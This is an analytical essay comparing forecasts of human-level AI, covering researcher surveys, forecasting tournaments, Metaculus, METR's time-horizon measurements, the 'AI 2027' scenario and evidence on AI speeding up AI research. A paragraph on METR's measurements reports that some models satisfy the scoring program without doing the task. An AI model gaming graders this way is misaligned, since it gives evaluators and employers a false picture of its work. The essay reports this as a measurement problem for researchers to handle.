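When only 10% or 15% of people respond to a survey, they may differ from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace notes that a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Her team pays respondents and sends reminders. It also keeps the invitation vague to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about AI risk. Almost everyone who starts the survey finishes it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

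The biases she could measure would make the dates slightly too late. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. According to Portfolio, employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the organisers draw their list. These employees may well expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff.

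Grace sees little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates. The trend in the forecasts is easier to trust than their level because the questions have stayed almost identical, so any oddities in the 2016 wording were still there in 2024.

### Tasks and whole occupations

The wording of the question matters most in the last column of the table. Grace and her colleagues randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question. One version asks about tasks, and another asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call full automation of labour. In December 2024 the forecast was 2042 for the task version and 2098 for the occupation version.

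These two dates are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, and the milestone for jobs should arrive no later than the one for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the instructions for both versions exclude it. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the respondents really expected AI to be better than people at everything, including AI research, and then to sit idle for generations.

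The most likely explanation for the gap is that people don't work out what "every task" implies. In the occupation version, they first consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons has a concrete obstacle in mind, while one who reads "every task" may think of things computers already do fairly well. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people who saw the occupation version were more sceptical to begin with. The organisers still say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and they attribute only part of it to the definitions and the framing.

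The gap between the occupation date and the task date shrank from about a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. Researchers have therefore revised the occupation date by more years than the task date, but the occupation date was so distant to begin with that the larger revision means little.

The form of the answer has a smaller effect. Some respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others give the probability that it will happen within a fixed number of years, and their answers tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the dates by ten to fifteen years within a single definition. The organisers average the two forms, but the average doesn't show which form captures what people believe.

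The forecast for 2041 depends heavily on which question is asked. The task version from December 2024 gives slightly less than even odds by then. For the occupation version, the 2023 respondents' averaged curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, so its value for 2041 can't be much above 10%. Both figures come from surveys of thousands of AI researchers, so a news report could accurately cite either one.

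### Other forecasters and other definitions

Definitions differ much more outside the AI Impacts series. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, reposted 2025) reports polls of several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median date for an even chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person was between 2040 and 2050. The AI Impacts survey a few years later gave a much later date, 2061, as one would expect, since it asked when machines would do every task better than people. By 2024, researchers' date for this harder milestone fell within the 2040 to 2050 range given earlier for the easier one.

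The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels and tournaments, also gives its experts and superforecasters a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked for the chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, rather than leaving that decision to a referee. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, reported a median chance of 80%. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

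The experts put the chance that the condition holds at 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 if it does at 50%, which gives an overall chance of about 40%. Multiplying two group medians is only approximate, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, some years after 2050. The experts therefore give AGI by 2041 a chance below 40%, and probably well below.

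Median forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, are much earlier. In late July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). Sarma and colleagues report that such estimates have fallen from about 50 years away to about five.

Metaculus settles these questions with lists of tests. For the weaker milestone, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game from limited play. For the stronger one, it has to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on sets of exam questions and programming problems. A system could pass all of these tests without being able to do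 other work, such as keeping a company's accounts.

| Who was forecasting | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system that passes the four tests for weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system that passes the harder list, including the model car | October 2032 |
| AI authors, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
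| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI authors, December 2024 | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Much of the seventy-year spread in the table comes from the different definitions in the second column. The Metaculus dates are early because passing a fixed list of tests is easier than doing all work. But definitions can't explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are later than the AI authors' date of 2042. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, which many people expect to be the hardest to automate, and sets no limit on cost. Machines that did every task better than people would easily meet it, so the institute's dates should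 be earlier.

One possible reason is that its definition refers to occupations, as did the wording that produced such late dates in the other survey. The panel also has to agree that AGI exists, and experts can argue for years after a machine first has the ability. The panellists are different people too. The published medians don't show how much each of these contributes. General pessimism about technology is unlikely to be the cause, because the institute's experts expect more from AI than the public does. According to Portfolio, they think generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%, and the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. The heads of the leading AI companies expect far more progress than the median expert.

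Some researchers say AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. In early October 2026 the technology news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median respondent expected it around 2030. The sample is tiny, and people who answer a news site's poll may be unusual. The definition is also much easier to meet than one that requires a system to do every task.

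### Forecasts that have come due

These disagreements about human-level AI won't be settled for some time, so forecasters can be graded only on smaller questions. In August 2021 Steinhardt published the results of his first round, in which he paid forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from American high-school competitions, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025.

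In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark. That was about four times the score forecasters had expected for that year, and they had expected it to take four years rather than one. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where they expected about 57% and the best model scored 67.5%. But they overestimated progress in recognising images that have been subtly altered to fool the program.

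The MATH forecasters were right that the existing trend was slow, but then the method changed. Minerva was a large model with extra training on mathematical text, and its developers had it write out its reasoning before answering, a technique that became popular only after the contest had opened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar jump in adding large numbers once people prompted models to work step by step. Researchers still disagree on how predictable such jumps are. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight applies here, except that this insight was a simple trick that worked on existing models.

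The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They first forecast alone, then tried to persuade one another in teams before giving their final answers. Most questions were about the long-term risk of catastrophe, but the organisers included some short-range ones so they could later check the forecasters' accuracy.

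They graded the first batch in 2025, including four questions about AI. For three of these, participants had predicted the best benchmark scores as of mid-2025. For the fourth, they had predicted when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

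| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the 57-subject knowledge test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average is 9.7% and the experts' is 24.6%. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both very poor. The superforecasters' median year for an Olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' 2030. Across all the subjects in the tournament, however, the institute found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics, where things usually change slowly and predicting the status quo works well. The same habit seems to have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

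Forecasters had seen all of this by 2026, and their predictions were still too low. The institute's current panel predicted a score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, but the measured score was 33%. When the benchmark came out in 2025, no model solved any of the hard problems without outside tools. The institute has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

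Forecasters who extend trend lines have also underestimated AI progress. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of AI coding agents, fitted a trend to the length of task that models could complete, using only models released before coding agents existed. All eight of the later leading models exceeded the trend, by a median factor of 3.6. The paper notes that the choice of models and a changing mix of tasks may have affected the result.

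### Are the dates for AGI too late?

The argument for this is that a forecaster who expects slow progress on mathematics tests probably expects slow progress towards AGI for the same reasons, and results on the tests have shown those reasons to be wrong. The 2022 tournament offers some support. Its superforecasters did worse than its experts on all four AI questions and also expected AGI later, giving it only about a one-in-five chance by 2050. If that pattern is general, the people who expect AGI latest have made the least accurate forecasts about AI so far.

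But the tournament tested the beliefs these people held in 2022, and many have since changed them. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave 2047 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. If they agree with the experts that this has an 80% chance of happening, their forecast implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. That is about twice the chance the 2022 group gave for 2050, although the two groups used different definitions. Adjusting a forecast for an error the forecaster has already corrected would count the same evidence twice.

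If forecasters correct themselves enough, their revisions should be unpredictable, because forecasters who knew they would move to an earlier date next year should move there now. The date in the AI Impacts survey has moved earlier in all three revisions. That would happen one time in eight if each revision were equally likely to go either way, so it is only weak evidence that forecasters correct too little. The trend in the forecasts is also not a reliable guide to the date itself. The date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, and on a straight line the distance reaches zero in 2030, but the line rests on four points and nearly half of the movement happened in one round.

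Another difficulty is the word "every" in the AI Impacts definition, which makes the date depend on whichever task machines learn last. If machines learn competition mathematics ten years earlier than expected but still can't do a plumber's job, high-level machine intelligence arrives no earlier. If, for illustration, there were five broad kinds of work and machines had an independent 80% chance of learning each by 2041, the chance of their learning all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. Raising one of the five to certainty after a benchmark surprise would lift the total only to 41%. In practice the five would not be independent, because a better general method would help with several at once, so the surprise should raise the total by more than this. The definition also covers physical work, which none of the benchmarks in these contests tested.

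The most common objection to the benchmark record is that high scores do not show that a system is usable. A benchmark problem comes with a complete statement and an answer that someone can check. Ordinary work often has neither, and the worker has to find out what the client wants and notice when something has gone wrong. Developers can train models directly on problems with checkable answers, so progress is likely to be fastest on the kind of problem used in benchmarks. Test questions also leak into training data, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks are often saturated within two years of their release. *The Customer Is the Builder* warns that completing one of the longer tasks used to measure coding agents also does not show that anyone could deploy the software and maintain it reliably.

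Contest organisers also introduce a selection effect. They need questions with numerical answers, so they choose existing benchmarks, and developers work hardest on the most closely watched benchmarks. The one disappointing result in Steinhardt's first round came from a test of whether a program could withstand deliberate interference. This may be significant, because such a test is closer to what people mean by a reliable system than a score on competition problems, but a single result is weak evidence.

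This reply explains why a high score might not lead to a useful product, but the forecasts in question were about the scores, and the forecasters got them wrong. Someone who says in 2026 that benchmarks never mattered should be able to show that he gave low odds to useful AI for that reason, and not because he expected low scores. The gap between how well models do on tests and how well they do at work may also narrow quickly if AI systems take over much of AI research, since researchers could then put far more effort into whatever the models still do badly. In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers at companies and those at universities tended to disagree about this possibility. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought that current methods were enough.

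The record justifies moving forecasts somewhat earlier, mostly for forecasters whose views have not changed since 2022, but it can't be used to calculate by how many years. A forecaster could be off by a factor of four about AI on a mathematics test and still be right about when an accountant can hand the bookkeeping over to AI.

Forecasts about tasks closer to real work will soon provide a better test. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents that work for hours at a time can probably already do the first and last of these, which would make both forecasts a little late. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 18% of American working hours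 by 2030 will be a harder test, because it depends on whether employers find the systems worth using.

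## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Many forecasts that put general-purpose AI before 2030 are based on METR's time-horizon curve rather than surveys. The curve has risen faster than METR first projected. Even if it rose far more slowly from now on, it would reach tasks that take a year of human work well before 2041, so the harder question is how closely an AI's time horizon matches the work that people can rely on it to do.

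### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that a program can mark. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, rated at eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

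Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task.

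Finally, Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240. They trust this slope more than the horizon of any one model. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the horizons are too long, but the slope hardly changes.

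A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean a model has an even chance on each task of that length. METR's tracker gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

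### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 of the newer models. The first five rows of the table come from that release.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
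| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a new set of tasks | |

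The Mythos interval comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. Only five of the 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours, so the scale ended there. On 20 November METR published an update with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, using figures from The Information, that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

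This is enough to check the early extrapolations. GPT-6 Astra came out about 505 days after o3. At one doubling every 207 days, the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues first measured for o3 would have grown to about ten hours in that time. At one every 143 days, the rate they found for 2024 models, it would have grown to 21 hours. Both figures are well below a working week of about 40 hours, so the extrapolations were too low, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. People who knew the trend well did little better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher recalls a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half of that median only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 came out.

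Forecasts have also overestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without the very large jumps those arguments implied.

The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the fit. METR's January release gives 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises,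 so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The models of 2024 were moving through that easier range, so the 89-day figure would overstate the pace of progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and from that model to Opus 4.5 the horizon grew 5.3-fold in nine months. This is a doubling about every 3.7 months, which is slower than 89 days but almost the same as the November figure.

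### From a week to a year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. That is 125 times the 16-hour task length that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, or almost exactly seven doublings. The dates below count from that month.

| Doubling time | Basis | Seven doublings take | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 1.7 years | Early 2028 |
| Four months | The rate most often quoted in 2026 | 2.3 years | Autumn 2028 |
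| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 4.0 years | Spring 2030 |

If the horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026, it must double 5.6 times to reach 2,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until the summer of 2028.

The choice among these rates hardly matters for 2041. AI would still reach the required task length by then if the length doubled only every 32 months, about nine times slower than the current pace. It would fall short only if growth nearly stopped, which shortages of chips, power or money could cause. The trend so far can't rule that out. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line, but an S-shaped curve also looks exponential before it levels off, and small differences in the data greatly change the estimate of its ceiling.

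### What the extrapolation leaves out

Some faults in the measurement are large but matter little to a forecast fifteen years ahead. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Changing the set of tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a term in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values, and this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 55% error shifts the date when the trend reaches a given horizon by about eleven weeks, and a 20% error shifts it by five or six. Even the two ends of the Mythos interval, 8.5 and 55 hours, are only eleven months apart at that rate.

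Cheating is a more awkward problem because it gets worse as models improve. Some models find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses software to search for such runs, and several people then review them. In June 2026 it published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating, and considered none of them robust. An employer would count a run with cheating as a failure, and perhaps as worse than an honest failure.

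A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a system people are supposed to rely on. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, though it doubled at almost the same rate. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

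The people whose times METR used had no background in the task, like new employees or freelance contractors. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A 40-hour task on METR's scale may therefore be a day's work or less for someone who already knows the project.

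The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but different levels, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Models struggle more with tasks that have no checkable answer. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met its standard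 for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

### Horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, makes the broadest attack on the extrapolation. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their agents succeed at tasks set by their own staff. He puts the 80% horizon on this work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that convert benchmark scores into METR horizons give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

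Much of that 33-fold gap could come from which people's working time is the baseline. A researcher at OpenAI who estimates how long a job would take has in mind someone who knows the code. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and if that ratio applies here, the gap shrinks to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam considers this effect too small to explain the difference, which is true unless the ratio is at the top of METR's range.

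The slow growth of the 80% horizon is harder to dismiss. According to OpenAI's November figures, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to those two groups, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn. It therefore doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon from the same fit rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

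The agents have become much better at long tasks, where they used to fail, but the length of task they can complete 80% of the time has stayed at about 15 minutes. A fit to two points is crude, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Bad requests would also lower the 80% figure. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as set, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, METR's assumption that the horizons at different success rates grow together doesn't hold in this data, and the 80% figure matters more for usability.

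Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours, or a working year, takes about 13 doublings. At four months each, they would be complete in early 2031. Finishing by December 2041 would allow up to 14 months each. If the 80% horizon really grew as slowly as from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, it would double about every 23 months and reach 2,000 hours around 2051. That date deserves little weight, since a change of a few percentage points in OpenAI's figures would move it by years. But on this measure the fifteen-year forecast is uncertain in a way that METR's chart doesn't show.

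### "AI 2027"

The best-known forecast built on the time-horizon trend is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional AI company whose agents take over its programming and then its research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and by the end of 2027 the company has AI far beyond human ability.

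In its central chart, the length of coding task that AI can complete, known as its time horizon, grows faster than exponentially because each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by a definite date. Kwa and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length. But the date depends heavily on the assumed 10%, and at 5% the limit would be 80 months.

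Readers began checking the scenario within months. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter noted that the chart showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August, and thought an eightfold rise within the year was implausible. Another noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a benchmark of software repairs by the end of the month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to about 75%, roughly half the predicted gain.

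The first commenter was right about 2025 but wrong about how long the rise would take. Naam's version of METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at four hours, at 80% success, in early 2026, only a few months behind the scenario. The gap has grown since then, and by late 2026 the scenario's line has reached tasks that take people months, while the measured horizon is about a week, even at 50% success.

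The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated actual progress at about 65% of the forecast pace, then at 70 to 90% in a later grading. An event that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 49 months at 65% of the pace and arrive in the spring of 2029. At 70 to 90%, it would arrive between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. This is a good record so far for a forecast that its critics considered fantastic. However, the gradings cover the part of the scenario in which AI is still mostly an assistant. The jump to superhuman ability depends on what happens once AI does the research, which can't be tested by the early milestones.

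### When AI speeds up AI research

The forecast of an abrupt jump rests on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort (which also needs computers for experiments), and more effort produces better models. Such a loop always speeds up progress, but it sustains itself only if each round of improvement causes a bigger one. If one improvement raises research effort by 10%, and that extra effort leads to an improvement worth another 7%, then 4.9%, and so on, the total gain levels off at 33%. If the second round were instead worth 12% and the third 14.4%, progress would keep accelerating, even with a fixed supply of computers.

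Evidence on the first two steps has been accumulating quickly. Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers worked inside Anthropic with access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of the increase in speed to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

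Some of Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gives these answers very little weight, but they could fit with a doubling. If coding and analysis take up half of a researcher's time and become 12 times as fast, while the other half doesn't change, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

It is unclear how much of this outsiders should believe, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR cautions that the index measures easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the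 acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

OpenAI's data point to a much weaker effect. Its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, and the median researcher's use costs about $2,400 a day. Staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents for three months, which implies that the agents are worth about as much as making the team two-thirds larger. Yet on OpenAI's version of Epoch's index, the company has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the whole field since late 2024. The two periods overlap, which hides some of any acceleration, but progress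 has plainly sped up by far less than a factor of eleven.

The agents' success also varies by task, from 79% on jobs monitoring the training of models to only 29% on those building environments to train and test them. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people, although one researcher who works on the first stage of training credited an agent with important ideas. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, and the November figures do not clearly show otherwise.

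Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computers for experiments makes extra research labour nearly useless. The shortage could still slow progress later, when labour is plentiful and every idea has to wait to be tested. METR foresaw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the visit.

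Forecasters have nonetheless changed their estimates. Kokotajlo now says that the intelligence explosion, the runaway version of the loop, will happen "in 2027 after all". The AI Futures Project's November update also gives full automation of AI research a better than even chance in 2027, judging by Mowshowitz's disagreement with it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He would still be surprised if full automation had not nearly happened by the end of 2028.

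A forecast that the loop will become self-sustaining within two years will be easy to check, but a miss would not refute the slower versions of the argument. If the loop never becomes self-sustaining and AI progress stays at its 2026 pace, METR's trend line still reaches tasks that take a person a working year around 2028. The loop therefore matters more for whether researchers can speed up the work that agents still do badly, such as judging which experiments are worth running, than for whether AI passes long software tests by 2041.

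## Predictions that deep learning would stop improving

METR's curve could still flatten. Some prominent researchers have been saying for years that deep learning was about to stop improving, or that it would stop short of human ability. Readers can judge these predictions as they would an optimist's, by checking what was supposed to happen, by when, and whether it did.

Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that it had not replaced a single radiologist. His essay, published in the magazine Nautilus, became one of the best-known sceptical forecasts about AI.

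### Marcus and the wall

Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Much of his evidence came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Given a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus also cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere in which even larger models began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as ordinary software does.

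The forecast is too vague to score because it is hedged with "perhaps", has no date, and uses "returns", which could mean two things. If Marcus meant the fall in a model's loss for each extra unit of computation, returns had been diminishing from the start, as the scaling laws describe. If he meant useful ability, he was wrong within months. He had named arithmetic as a subject in which deep learning struggled, and three months later Google announced Minerva, which made an unexpected jump in competition mathematics.

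Marcus had also given this warning before 2022. He wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that the field might well be approaching a wall, and he dated his first warning to 2012. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the 2022 essay as an explanation of why scaling would not reach AGI. That claim is different from the prediction of a wall, and it is still unresolved.

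Marcus's forecasts for single years are easier to check. In *Review of past predictions* (2025), he said there would be no AGI by the end of 2025, although Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any human by then. He also said no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

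If "high confidence" means 90%, getting 16 of 17 predictions right is good calibration, with a Brier score of 0.057. But Marcus graded his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, and his summary of the year includes subjective judgements, such as that GPT-5 was underwhelming. Most AI researchers would also have bet against AGI within twelve months. Marcus's forecast was more accurate than Musk's, but a forecaster who expected rapid progress and AGI in 2032 would have made the same prediction.

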